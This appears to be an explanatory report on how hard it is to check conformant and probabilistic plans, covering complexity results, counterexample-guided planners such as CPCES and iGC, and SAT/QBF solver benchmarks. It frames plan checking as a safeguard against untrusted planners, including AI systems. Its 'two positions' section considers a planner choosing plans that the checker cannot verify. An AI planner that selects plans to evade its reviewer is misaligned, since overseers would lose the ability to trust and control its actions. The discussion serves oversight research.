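# Whether worst-case complexity of plan validation predicts the difficulty of reviewing actual plans

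## What does checking a plan under uncertainty involve, and how hard is it in the worst case?

Plan validation means deciding whether a proposed course of action will reach its goal. Researchers study it in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing sequences of actions from a formal description of the world. The task is easy when the description leaves nothing uncertain, but it becomes hard when something is unknown, such as which of several faults a machine has or whether a motor will start. Since the late 1990s, a series of theorems has established precisely how hard it is in the worst case. It is less clear how much someone reviewing a particular plan under a deadline can learn from these results.

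A planner, which may be a person, a program or an AI system, proposes a plan, and a reviewer accepts or rejects it. The reviewer may use a checker, a procedure that decides whether the plan meets its goal in a given model. Many safeguards separate planning from approval in this way so that people can use a planner they do not fully trust. This protects them only if the reviewer can tell a good plan from a bad one in the time available.

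### Models and plans

A checker works on a domain model, which formally describes the possible starting states, the actions and their effects, and the goal. A state is usually a list of facts, each true or false. *Complexity and approximation studies of finding polynomially bounded length plans* (Baral, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) expresses the effects of an action as rules of the form "a causes f if f₁, …, fₘ". If all the conditions hold just before action a, f holds just after it, and any fact that no rule changes keeps its value.

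In classical planning, the starting state is known and every action has exactly one outcome, so one simulation settles whether a plan is valid. The checker applies each action in turn from the starting state, then looks at whether the goal holds at the end. Baral and colleagues show that this method stays fast even when the goal restricts the whole course of events, as when a spy plane must reach its target without being detected on the way. Checking can become hard even without uncertainty. Behnke, Höller and Biundo prove this in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* for hierarchical task network planning, where a plan must also follow from a prescribed way of breaking large tasks into smaller ones.

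When the starting state is uncertain, a plan is conformant if it is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state, with no observations along the way. For example, a fixed course of drugs is conformant if it cures the patient whichever of four diseases they have, without any tests during treatment. Let S₀ be the set of possible starting states and Res(π, s) the state that results from running plan π from s. Then π is conformant if Res(π, s) satisfies the goal for every s in S₀. A counterexample state is a state in S₀ from which the plan fails. *Intelligent Belief State Sampling for Conformant Planning* (Grastien and Scala, 2017) also counts it as a failure if an action is impossible when the plan reaches it.

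An action may also have several possible outcomes. Haslum and Jonsson, in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, study the case in which nobody can assign probabilities to these outcomes, either because the process is too complex to model or because other agents act independently. A conformant plan must then reach the goal from every possible initial state, whatever the outcomes of its actions.

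Guaranteed success is often too much to ask, so a reviewer will accept a plan that probably works. Such a plan comes with a model that assigns probabilities to starting states or outcomes. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 2013; originally 1997) gives the standard definition of the problem: given a plan, a domain and a threshold θ, decide whether the plan reaches the goal with probability at least θ.

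In one published example, the goal is to build a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat works with probability 0.5. Building the castle works with probability 0.5 if there is a moat and 0.25 if there is not. Under the plan "dig, dig, build", a moat exists after two attempts with probability 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. A reviewer would accept this plan if the threshold were 0.4 but not if it were 0.5.

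The obvious way to check a conformant plan is to simulate it from every possible starting state. This is easy with two unknown facts, but n unknown facts allow up to 2^n starting states. With 60 unknown facts, the check could take about 36 years at a billion simulations per second. The theorems concern whether a cleverer method could always avoid this enumeration.

### Four classes of problem

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. NP contains those in which every "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist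 Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. But checking a proposed group means looking up only 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly.

The class coNP, the counterpart of NP, contains the problems in which every "no" answer has a short, quickly checkable counterexample. Checking a conformant plan is one of these problems, because a reviewer can show that a plan is flawed by naming a starting state from which it fails, and one simulation confirms the failure. There is in general no such shortcut for showing that a plan is sound, because it must work from every possible starting state.

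Checking a plan whose outcomes have probabilities involves counting. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems where the task is to count how many possibilities succeed, and each possibility is easy to check. PP is the yes-or-no version, where the task is to decide whether more than half of them succeed. The two are about equally powerful, because the count is enough to decide whether more than half succeed, and repeating the yes-or-no test with different thresholds is enough to find the count. PP includes all of NP and coNP. It probably goes well beyond them, since Seinosuke Toda showed that the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of classes above NP, reduces to counting.

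A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class. Theorists establish worst-case hardness, the claim that no efficient method handles every instance, by translating a problem already known to be complete into the new one.

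### A one-step plan that is hard to check

The translation for plan checking starts from a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A literal is a fact or its negation, a term is one or more literals joined by "and", and a DNF formula is one or more terms joined by "or". The formula is a tautology if it is true no matter which of the facts are true.

We can build a domain model from any DNF formula φ over the facts x₁, …, xₙ. At the start, all n facts are unknown and one further fact, the goal g, is false. The model has one action, a, and each term of φ gives a rule that a causes g if all the literals of that term hold. The plan is to perform a once.

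From a given starting state, g becomes true exactly when at least one rule fires, which happens exactly when at least one term of φ is true there. So the plan works from that state if and only if φ is true in it, and the plan is conformant if and only if φ is a tautology. If all starting states are equally likely, the plan's probability of success is the number of assignments that satisfy φ, divided by 2^n.

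A small case makes this concrete. Three switches sit behind a locked panel, nobody knows their positions, and the action is to press a start button. The machine starts under any of four rules:

- A: x₁ and x₂
- B: not x₁, and x₃
- C: not x₂, and not x₃
- D: x₁ and x₃

| Start (x₁x₂x₃) | Rules that fire | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | C | yes |
| 001 | B | yes |
| 010 | none | no |
| 011 | B | yes |
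| 100 | C | yes |
| 101 | D | yes |
| 110 | A | yes |
| 111 | A, D | yes |

The plan succeeds from seven of the eight starts, a probability of 0.875, and fails only from 010. It therefore meets a threshold of one half but fails as a conformant plan. Adding a fifth rule, "x₂, and not x₃", makes the formula a tautology, so the plan always works. A reviewer who tried only the other seven starts would see the same results with or without the fifth rule.

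The translation is fast because it writes only one rule per term. A fast checker for these one-step plans would therefore give a fast test for whether a DNF formula is a tautology. The formula φ fails to be a tautology exactly when its negation has a satisfying assignment. That negation is in conjunctive normal form, and deciding whether such formulas are satisfiable is NP-complete. So checking conformant plans is coNP-complete, even for plans of one step. Computing the exact success probability is harder still. Subtracting the number of assignments that satisfy φ from 2^n gives the number that satisfy its negation, so a method for computing the probability exactly could be used to solve every problem in #P. Deciding whether the probability exceeds a threshold is PP-complete.

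### Who proved what

Authors who mention that checking conformant plans is hard tend to cite papers from around 2000, but several of those papers are mainly about finding plans. Haslum and Jonsson's main theorem is that deciding whether any conformant plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it can require memory exponential in the size of the model. In *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, Rintanen (2004) gives a new proof of this hardness that holds even if every action is deterministic and only the start is uncertain. He also shows that the problem is harder still for plans that branch on partial observations. Much of the difficulty comes from how long plans can get, and none of it automatically carries over to reviewing a short plan that already exists.

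The complexity of checking follows more directly from the work of Baral and colleagues, who restrict attention to plans of polynomial length. They write conformant planning as a statement with two quantifiers: there exists a plan such that, for all values of the unknown facts, the plan succeeds. Some of the same researchers had already shown that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and the 2003 paper extends the result to goals about the whole course of a plan. When the reviewer is given a specific plan, only the "for all" part is left to check. Simulation can check the plan for any one set of values, so the problem is in coNP by definition. Grastien and Scala credit the completeness result for checking to a separate note they wrote in 2017.

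For probabilistic planning, Goldsmith and colleagues prove that evaluating a plan is PP-complete, both for fixed sequences of actions and for plans that branch but never loop. The journal version is *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk. For looping plans, the complexity of evaluation rises to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

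### Where the difficulty sits

In the switch example, the plan is "press the button" for every formula. A reviewer could read it in a second, and all the difficulty is in the rules. The same is true in the proof by Goldsmith and colleagues, where the plan is one action performed twice. The first time, the action picks a random assignment, and the second time, it moves to the goal if that assignment satisfies the formula.

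The theorems treat the domain model as part of the input, so the worst case covers every possible model. A reviewer at a warehouse or a power station works with the same model or few models repeatedly, while the plan changes from day to day. The DNF translation gives no reason to think that plans for a fixed, ordinary model are hard to check. Determining whether a plan alone can make checking hard requires a different construction.

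The compactness of the model also adds to the worst-case difficulty, because a few lines of rules over n facts can describe 2^n states. Goldsmith and colleagues compare compact models with ones that list every state explicitly, for which evaluating a fixed sequence of actions falls into a class inside P. The states in an explicit model still have to be enumerated, but whoever writes the model does this beforehand.

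### What the theorems leave open

The most obvious limitation of a worst-case result is that it doesn't show how often hard inputs occur. If P ≠ NP, every fast checker gives a wrong answer, or no answer, on some inputs, but people might submit such plans every week or not once in a decade.

Problem size also matters, because completeness concerns how difficulty grows as n increases without limit and doesn't determine the difficulty at any particular n. Twenty unknown facts give about a million starting states, and a laptop can simulate a short plan from all of them in seconds.

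A reviewer may also accept an approximate answer. The difference between a success probability of 0.8749 and one of 0.8751 seldom matters, and estimating a probability by sampling is a different problem from computing it exactly. Baral and colleagues describe another kind of approximation, which tracks each fact as true, false or unknown and runs in polynomial time. It never accepts a flawed plan, but it fails to confirm some good ones. For instance, it would not confirm the five-rule version of the switch plan. At least one of the rules always fires, but no particular rule is certain to, so the method leaves the goal at "unknown".

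The model can also be wrong. A checker establishes that a plan works in the model, but if the machine has a fourth switch that nobody wrote down, even a perfect check of the other three proves little about the real machine. Complexity theory doesn't measure this kind of error, which may be the larger worry for many real plans.

### Whether the hardness is certain

The claim that checking is hard rests on unproven conjectures. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), theorists lack the tools to prove strong lower bounds, so they show that a problem is hard assuming P ≠ NP or something similar. The classes that matter for checking run from P through NP and coNP to PP and PSPACE, and nobody has proved that any of the later ones differs from P. EXPSPACE, the class in the results about finding plans, is known to differ from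 P. If P = NP, then P = coNP too, and conformant plans could be checked in polynomial time. The probabilistic result is a little safer because PP contains NP, so P ≠ NP would imply P ≠ PP, while P = NP is not known to imply P = PP.

In early December 2026 P versus NP was still open. Fortnow calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, and he tells readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. The nearest recent advance came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that theorists have regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The proofs concern the permanent, a function of a square matrix that is as hard to compute as any problem in the counting class #P. They show that no polynomial-size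 circuit can compute the permanent using only addition and multiplication. But ordinary programs can also manipulate individual bits, and Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it is still unknown whether #P functions have polynomial-time algorithms.

The exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, held that satisfiability needs time exponential in the number of facts, even when each clause has only three literals. An algorithm from October 2026 refuted it, so we can no longer safely take "coNP-complete" to mean "takes exponential time". Assuming P ≠ NP, coNP-complete problems still need more than polynomial time, but that covers a wide range of running times. The practical effect looks small. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat the technique behind today's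 SAT solvers, the programs that search for satisfying assignments.

### Two positions

An optimist thinks that the complexity class of plan checking predicts very little about how hard actual plans are to review. Grastien and Scala report that finding counterexamples is coNP-complete, but they call the resulting satisfiability problem "quite simple to solve" because the plan is already known and only the starting state is left to search for. They are describing their own benchmark problems, and extending the point to review in general is a reconstruction, though a natural one. People build machines, depots and procedures so that they can understand them, and models of these systems are orderly for the same reason. A planner that found a working plan presumably had some way of telling that it works, which a checker might reuse. Fortnow makes a broader claim about computing, saying that apart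 from breaking codes, he is running out of real problems for which anyone still needs P = NP.

The pessimist starts from that exception. Codes are hard to break because someone chose the instances to be hard, and a reviewer's instances come from a planner. This argument is also a reconstruction, since the planning papers above do not make it. If a planner gains from approval and can search far more widely than the checker can, easy checks on ordinary plans are weak evidence about the next plan, because the planner may have picked it for being one the checker cannot handle. This can happen without malice, since a search that keeps whatever passes the checker will collect bad plans the checker missed along with the good ones. The worry is serious only if hard-to-check plans exist in the models that reviewers actually use, where the DNF translation is no help, and a planner can find them and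 has some reason to.

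## How long does it take to check the plans that planners produce?

Many planners that deal with uncertainty generate a candidate plan, check it, and revise it if it fails, so one run can involve hundreds of checks. Researchers time these runs on shared collections of test problems. The results show how long it takes to check plans that a program produced, in models that were not built to encode a hard formula.

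### Turning a plan into a formula

*Intelligent Belief State Sampling for Conformant Planning* (Grastien and Scala, 2017) describes a checker that gives a SAT solver a formula that can be true only if the plan fails from some starting state.

Suppose the plan is a₁, …, aₖ. The formula contains a separate copy of every fact for each moment from 0, before the first action, to k, after the last. Let xᵢ stand for fact x at moment i. The formula joins three parts with "and":

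1. **Start.** The facts at moment 0 fit the model's description of the possible starting states.
2. **Updates.** For every fact x and every step i, xᵢ ↔ C⁺ ∨ (xᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬C⁻). Here C⁺ is the condition under which action aᵢ makes x true, and C⁻ is the condition under which it makes x false, both read at moment i−1. In words, x holds after the action if the action made it true, or if it held already and the action did not undo it.
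3. **Failure.** Either the precondition of some action aᵢ is false at moment i−1, or the goal is false at moment k.

The third part needs the "or" because a single impossible action ruins a plan. A formula that required every precondition to fail would not detect most flawed plans. The updates ignore preconditions, so after an impossible action they describe states that could never arise. This doesn't affect the result, because the plan has already failed by then.

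If the solver finds values that make the formula true, the values at moment 0 describe a counterexample state. If it proves that no such values exist, the formula is unsatisfiable and the plan is valid. Given enough time, this checker therefore accepts all valid plans and only those.

The formula has one variable for each fact at each moment, which comes to tens of thousands for a long plan in a large model, but the starting state and the updates determine most of them. Actions with uncertain effects leave more variables free. *Non-Deterministic Conformant Planning Using a Counterexample-Guided Incremental Compilation to Classical Planning* (Scala and Grastien, 2021) adds variables that select an outcome each time such an action occurs, so the number of free choices grows with the length of the plan.

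### A robot on a grid

Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Counter-Example Based Planning Under Uncertainty* (2025), illustrates conformant planning with a robot on a 5×5 grid. The robot has no sensors and could be on any of the 25 squares. It can move north, south, east or west, and it stays where it is if it hits the outer wall. The goal is to reach the centre square, (3,3).

Ten facts describe the robot's position, x₁ to x₅ for its column and y₁ to y₅ for its row, and exactly one fact in each group is true at the start. No action has a precondition, so the failure part of the formula is just the condition that x₃ and y₃ are not both true at the end. The updates for "east" make x₅ true if x₄ or x₅ was true before, give x₂, x₃ and x₄ the previous values of x₁, x₂ and x₃, and make x₁ false.

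The plan "north four times, east three times, west twice, south twice" always leaves the robot in row 3, because four moves north bring it to row 5 from any row and two moves south then bring it to row 3. Its column is harder to track. Each cell in the table below lists the starting columns from which the robot would now be in the column named at the top.

| Moves so far (east–west only) | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 |
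|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 east | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4, 5 |
| 2 east | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 east | – | – | – | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 east, 1 west | – | – | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | – |
| 3 east, 2 west | – | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | – | – |

The robot finishes in column 3 unless it began in column 1. The formula is therefore satisfiable, and the solver can return any of the five squares in column 1 as a counterexample state. Adding a fourth move east fixes the plan, because the robot then reaches column 5 from any starting column, and two moves west take it to column 3. The formula for this 12-step plan has 130 variables and no solution. One can prove the plan valid by treating rows and columns separately, without checking each of the 25 squares.

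### Planning by counterexample

Grastien and Scala's planner, CPCES, uses failed checks to improve its plans. It starts with an empty plan and an empty sample of starting states. In each round, it checks the current plan. If the solver returns a counterexample state, CPCES adds it to the sample and calls a classical planner to find a new plan that works from every state in the sample. CPCES gives the classical planner one copy of the facts for each sampled state and makes every action operate on all the copies at once. It stops when a check finds no counterexample, or when the classical planner proves that no plan works for the whole sample.

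In Zhang's example, the empty plan fails from (2,2), and CPCES replaces it with "east, north". That plan fails from (2,5), and its replacement fails from (4,1). The next candidate is the plan in the table, which fails from (1,1). The repaired plan passes the fifth check, so CPCES needs only four of the 25 squares.

Those four squares would not be a safe quick test for later plans. The plan "west three times, east twice, north four times, south twice" reaches the centre from all four of them but misses it from every square in column 5. This can happen because CPCES collects the states that refute its own failed attempts, and another planner can fail in other ways. A reviewer would need a basis, which is a set of starting states such that any plan that works from all of them works from every starting state. Grastien and Scala (2018) point out in *Sampling Strategies for Conformant Planning*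 that two opposite corners form a basis for this grid, so two simulations would be enough to determine whether a plan is valid. They also prove that the sample CPCES ends with need not contain a basis.

The same paper gives an upper limit on the number of rounds CPCES can take. For the grid the limit is 11, one more than the total number of rows and columns the robot might start in. In general the limit can grow exponentially with conformant width, which measures how many uncertain facts bear on one goal or precondition. In practice, CPCES often needs only a small fraction of the possible starting states. In one problem from the 2017 paper, a robot must find and throw away two objects, each of which could be in any of 64 places. That makes 4,096 possible starting states, of which CPCES used 129.

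The choice of counterexample considerably affects the number of rounds. In *Computing Superior Counter-Examples for Conformant Planning*, Zhang, Grastien and Scala (2020) had the solver search for states that expose several new difficulties at once. The average number of rounds fell from 61 to 3 on a set of bomb-defusing problems.

### How long the checks took

In the run with two objects, CPCES took 1,508 seconds. The classical planner used 1,348 of them and the SAT solver used 48, or well under half a second per check. *Intelligent Belief State Sampling for Conformant Planning* gives this breakdown for eight runs. In the four that lasted over a minute, the solver took less than 7% of the time. Its share reached 20% in one short run, where it took 0.9 seconds.

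The 2020 experiments give a rough time per check for ten domains, or groups of problems. The original planner's average time for finding counterexamples, divided by its average number of rounds, is between 0.03 and 1.1 seconds. This probably understates how long a reviewer would wait to check a finished plan, because early rounds test short plans with obvious flaws, while in the last round the plan is usually long and the solver has to prove that no counterexample exists.

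Fang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) report a larger set of measurements in *Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning*. They modified GC, a planner that finds a plan for one starting state and then inserts actions until the plan works from the others. GC checked its plans by simulating them from a list of starting states, which it shortened where it could. The new version, iGC, uses the SAT check instead and extends the plan only for the counterexamples that the solver returns. It also simplifies the formula and removes stretches of the plan that make no difference to the sampled states.

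Fang and colleagues ran iGC and eight other planners on 1,179 problems from 50 domains, with a limit of one hour per problem. iGC solved 989. The next best planner, DNF, solved 784, and GC solved 761.

One of the problems, coins-21, has about 10¹⁶ possible starting states. At a billion simulations per second, testing a single plan from all of them would take nearly four months. iGC looked at 84 starting states individually, and in 24 seconds it found a plan of 1,009 actions and proved it valid. GC ran out of memory on the same problem. On another problem, with 20.7 million starting states, iGC looked at four of them and took 0.14 seconds.

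iGC and CPCES had solved problems in common in 40 domains, and for these the study gives average checking times. iGC's average was under 7 seconds in 37 of the 40 domains and under one second in 27. The times appear to be totals for all the checks in a run, so a reviewer with one plan to check would usually wait less. In the three slower domains the averages were 11, 33 and 54 seconds.

Checking time also depends on how the checker writes the formula. In the or-dispose domain, one version of CPCES averaged 42 rounds and 41 seconds of checking, or about a second per round. iGC went through 119 rounds in 1.6 seconds, which is roughly 70 times faster per round, although both planners use the same SAT solver, Z3. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to iGC's simpler formulas and shorter plans. A check may therefore be slow because the plan was translated clumsily into a formula rather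 than because the plan is difficult.

### When checking was the slow part

Other figures from the same study are less encouraging, because checking was clearly the bottleneck in two domains. Fang and colleagues also ran iGC with the simpler formulas, the shorter plans or both switched off to measure what each improvement contributed, and they averaged over the problems that all four versions solved. With both improvements on, checking took 304 of 330 seconds in the domain "reward" and 171 of 190 in "retrieve". In the long CPCES runs, the bottleneck had instead been the search for a plan.

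Yet "reward" and "retrieve" are also among the 37 domains in which checking averaged under 7 seconds. The planner is the same in both comparisons, and only the selection of problems differs:

| Domain | Average checking time on problems CPCES also solved | Average checking time on problems all versions of iGC solved |
|---|---|---|
| reward | 2.8 s | 304 s |
| retrieve | 1.5 s | 171 s |
| coins | 0.5 s | 34 s |
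| push-to | 0.05 s | 22 s |
| grid-wall | 6.2 s | 0.5 s |

In "reward", one version of CPCES solved only five of the 15 problems, so the first average covers at most five. The second can cover up to 11, and the extra problems raise it about 110-fold. In "grid-wall" the effect is reversed, because CPCES solved all 18 problems and the weakest version of iGC solved only eight. A statement such as "checks take a few seconds" thus depends heavily on which problems the weakest planner in the comparison could solve.

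Plans that were slow to check in these domains might be easier to check by another method. The older GC, which relies on simulation, solved all 15 problems in both "reward" and "retrieve", while iGC solved 12 and 14 respectively. Simulation may suit these models better than a SAT formula does. However, the two planners produced different plans, and GC's were about half as long, so the checking method may not be the only reason for the difference.

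Simplifying the formula did not always help either. In "coins", simplification raised the average checking time from 15 to 57 seconds when iGC ran without the step that shortens plans. The simplified formula led the solver to return different counterexamples, and the plans that iGC built from them were about twice as long.

### Which plans reach the averages

The averages leave out every problem that a planner failed to solve, including any where a single check used up the whole hour. iGC failed on 190 problems, and Fang and colleagues trace many of these failures to causes other than checking. In several domains iGC could not extend any plan to cover all the starting states, and in others it could not read the problem file properly. One file took 98 seconds to read and 0.01 seconds to solve. But despite its strong overall score, iGC also did relatively badly on 101 problems with especially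 uncertain starting states, solving 56 of them while a planner called CNF solved 84.

A related bias affects the plans themselves. Both CPCES and iGC return a plan only after checking it, so the data include only plans that the planner's own checker could verify within the time limit. If iGC had found a valid plan that took Z3 a week to verify, it would have timed out. These experiments were therefore very unlikely to find a plan that was easy to produce but hard to check.

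People also wrote the test problems, to compare planners. Most are puzzles about grids, packages, coins or bombs, in which the same few rules apply to every object and larger versions only add more objects. Even the deliberately difficult problems were designed to challenge something other than plan checking. Grastien and Scala designed their walled grids to have a conformant width of two, which makes them hard for planners that rely on low width. CPCES solved all 18 grids, the largest of which had 400 squares.

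The figures are still good evidence about reviewing the output of a similar planner in a similar model. Some of the plans had more than a thousand actions, far too many for a person to trace by hand, and the solver usually checked them in seconds. An independent check is still worth having because a planner may return invalid plans. Grastien and Scala left GC out of their 2017 comparison partly because it had reportedly returned plans for two problems that have no solution.

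The SAT check takes only a plan and a model as input, so a reviewer can apply it to a plan from any source, including a language model. The timings are harder to generalize because they come from search programs that weren't designed to produce plans that are difficult to check. Easy-to-check plans even helped iGC, since shorter plans sped up its own checks.

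## Why do SAT and QBF solvers succeed, and does that success extend to plan checking?

CPCES and iGC can check long plans in seconds because SAT solvers are fast on the formulas these planners produce, even though the same solvers need exponential time in the worst case. If researchers knew exactly why solvers do so well in practice, a reviewer could predict whether the solvers would also be fast on plans from a new source. Researchers have several partial explanations, but none reliably predicts solving time.

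### How clause learning works

Most leading SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. They work on a formula in conjunctive normal form, which is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause is one or more literals joined by "or".

The five-rule version of the switch plan makes a small example. The plan fails only if no rule fires, so each rule becomes a clause that forbids it from firing:

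- A: not x₁, or not x₂
- B: x₁, or not x₃
- C: x₂, or x₃
- D: not x₁, or not x₃
- E: not x₂, or x₃

A solver might proceed as follows:

1. **Guess.** It sets x₁ to true.
2. **Propagate.** Clause A can now be true only if x₂ is false, and clause D only if x₃ is false. The solver sets both.
3. **Meet a conflict.** Clause C needs x₂ or x₃ to be true, but both are false.
4. **Learn a clause.** The solver traces the conflict back to its causes. Clauses C and D together imply "x₂, or not x₁", and adding clause A reduces this to "not x₁". The solver stores that as a new clause.
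5. **Backtrack.** It undoes the guess and sets x₁ to false. Clause B then makes x₃ false, clause C makes x₂ true, and clause E fails. There is no guess left to undo, so the formula has no solution and the plan always works.

Without clause E, the fifth step produces no conflict and leaves x₁ false, x₂ true and x₃ false. This assignment is 010, the only starting state from which the four-rule plan fails.

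Learning helps more in larger formulas. Suppose the switches belong to a machine with many other unknown facts, and the solver has guessed 50 of those before it tries x₁. The conflict doesn't depend on the earlier guesses, so the learned clause is still "not x₁". The solver can jump back past all 50 guesses, and it never sets x₁ to true again. A search that only undid its latest guess could repeat the same conflict for each of the 2⁵⁰ combinations of those 50 facts.

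Modern solvers combine this method with many rules of thumb. They simplify the formula first, restart the search periodically, and prefer to guess variables that appeared in recent conflicts. They also delete many of the clauses they learn, because keeping them all would exhaust memory.

### What solvers can do in competitions

Developers compare their solvers every year on a new selection of formulas. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports on 400 formulas, including 62 whose answers were previously unknown. The best single-core solver solved 327 within 5,000 seconds each, and the best parallel solver solved 337 within 1,000 seconds each.

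In plan checking, "no solution" means that the plan is valid, so a reviewer must be able to trust that answer in particular. The competition accepts it only with a proof that a separate program has confirmed. Codel and colleagues say that checking a proof takes roughly as long as solving the formula, though one proof format allows much faster checks. A reviewer can therefore confirm the answer without having to trust the solver, often in about twice the computing time.

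More hardware helps only up to a point. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob, gives results from the 2026 competition. Mallob solved 300 formulas with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds per formula, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds, which is five times as much computing in total. The best sequential solver solved 276. The organisers choose a new set of formulas each year, so these counts don't indicate a decline since 2025. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* lists a planned total of between 300 and 600 formulas for 2026.

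QBF solvers handle a more general problem than SAT solvers do. In a quantified Boolean formula, "there exists" and "for all" can alternate, as in "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move that wins". Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. *The QBF Gallery 2026* (Peyrer and Pulina, 2026) reports the latest evaluation of QBF solvers, which had one track for formulas in conjunctive normal form and another for formulas written as circuits.

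| Evaluation | Formulas | Time limit | Solved by the winner | Solved by at least one qualified solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT 2025, sequential | 400 | 5,000 s | 327 (82%) | – |
| SAT 2025, parallel | 400 | 1,000 s | 337 (84%) | – |
| QBF 2026, normal form | 306 | 900 s | 154 (50%) | 188 (61%) |
| QBF 2026, circuits | 376 | 900 s | 222 (59%) | 297 (79%) |

The percentages don't measure how much harder QBF is, since the time limits and formulas differ. The QBF organisers also removed new formulas that every solver could solve, which lowers the scores. In the circuit track, other solvers solved 75 formulas that the winner did not (the gap between the last two columns), so a reviewer whose checker times out has good reason to try a different one.

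However, agreement between solvers can be weak evidence that an answer is correct, because the solvers may share faulty software. Six solver versions reported that one formula about the game Connect Four had no solution, while 13 others reported that it had one. The organisers confirmed the majority's answer with a certificate and disqualified the six. Five of these were versions of HybridQBF, whose developers later linked the errors to one build of a preprocessing program. The sixth also used that program.

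### Vardi's objection to worst-case theory

In January 2014 a workshop in Banff brought together complexity theorists and the engineers who build SAT solvers. Theorists had proved that current solvers take exponential time on certain families of formulas, but engineers were still using them to solve industrial problems with millions of variables. In *Boolean Satisfiability*, an editorial about the meeting, Vardi concludes that worst-case analysis "sheds very little light on the behavior of algorithms on real-life instances". He thinks that average-case theory offers little guidance either, and he calls for a new theory of "complexity in practice".

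This is the best-known statement of the optimist's view as applied to SAT. If an engineer can learn so little about chip designs from the worst case, a reviewer can presumably learn little about ordinary plans from it.

But Vardi also writes that nobody understands why the solvers' particular heuristics work so well, or why they work less well in some areas. Without that understanding, the solvers' track record on certain kinds of formula supports predictions about more formulas of the same kinds, but much weaker predictions about formulas from an untested source.

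### Proposed explanations

One possible explanation for solvers' success is that practical formulas have small **backdoors**. A backdoor is a set of variables for which any choice of values leaves a formula that a simple, fast method can settle. If the backdoor has b variables, 2^b runs of that method are enough to settle the original formula. *Relating Proof Complexity Measures and Practical Hardness of SAT* cites earlier findings that real-world formulas often have small backdoors.

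The formula for checking a plan always has an obvious backdoor. If every action has a definite effect, this backdoor is the set of facts unknown at the start, because propagation alone can simulate the plan once they are fixed. This guarantees a fast check when few facts are unknown, but it doesn't explain the best results, such as iGC's on coins-21, where the backdoor allows about 10¹⁶ combinations. The solver must have benefited from some further regularity.

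Two other explanations concern how the variables connect. A formula can be drawn as a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. The formula has **community structure** if the points form clusters with few lines between them. Formulas from chip design often have this structure because chips consist of modules, and a solver may be able to deal with one module at a time. But clusters alone don't make a formula easy. Thirty copies of a hard formula, each with its own variables, form 30 clusters with no lines between them, and solving the whole is at least as hard as solving one copy.

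**Treewidth** measures how far the graph is from being a tree. A chain of variables has treewidth 1, and a large square grid has a high treewidth. An algorithm can work through the graph piece by piece in time that grows exponentially only with the treewidth, so low treewidth guarantees an efficient method. High treewidth predicts much less about difficulty. For example, a single clause with 1,000 variables has a treewidth of 999 because it links every pair of them, but making one literal true satisfies it.

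The 2026 QBF results include DynQBF, a solver built on this idea. It came last in the normal-form track, solving 25 of the 306 formulas, although no other solver solved two of those. It did best of all on formulas researchers had designed to test solvers' limits, completing all but two of the types. A method that exploits one kind of structure can thus excel on formulas with that structure and be nearly useless on others.

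The fourth explanation comes from random formulas. If every clause has three randomly chosen literals, the formula almost certainly has a solution below about 4.27 clauses per variable and almost certainly has none above that ratio. This abrupt change is called the **phase transition**. Random formulas close to it take solvers the longest, so the ratio predicts difficulty well for random formulas of a given size. Formulas about plans aren't random, though, and adding easy clauses about new variables changes their ratio without affecting their difficulty.

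Simpler measures do not predict difficulty any better. Peyrer and Pulina found no strong correlation between the difficulty of normal-form QBFs and their number of clauses, variables or quantifier alternations. In the circuit track, formulas with more variables tended to take slightly longer. In *The QBF Gallery 2023*, Heisinger, Pulina and Seidl (2026) give an extreme example from the previous evaluation, in which solvers solved all 27 formulas in a family that averaged 3.8 million logic gates but none of the 10 in a family that averaged about 20,000.

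### Small formulas that need long proofs

One theoretical measure does identify some formulas as hard for a solver. When a clause-learning solver shows that a formula has no solution, its steps amount to a proof in a system called resolution. Resolution has a single rule, which infers "P, or Q" from "P, or x" and "Q, or not x". A proof is complete when it derives the empty clause, which is always false.

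In the switch example, the learned clause "not x₁" came from two such steps. Clauses C and E give x₃, x₃ and clause B give x₁, and x₁ contradicts the learned clause. The whole refutation takes five steps.

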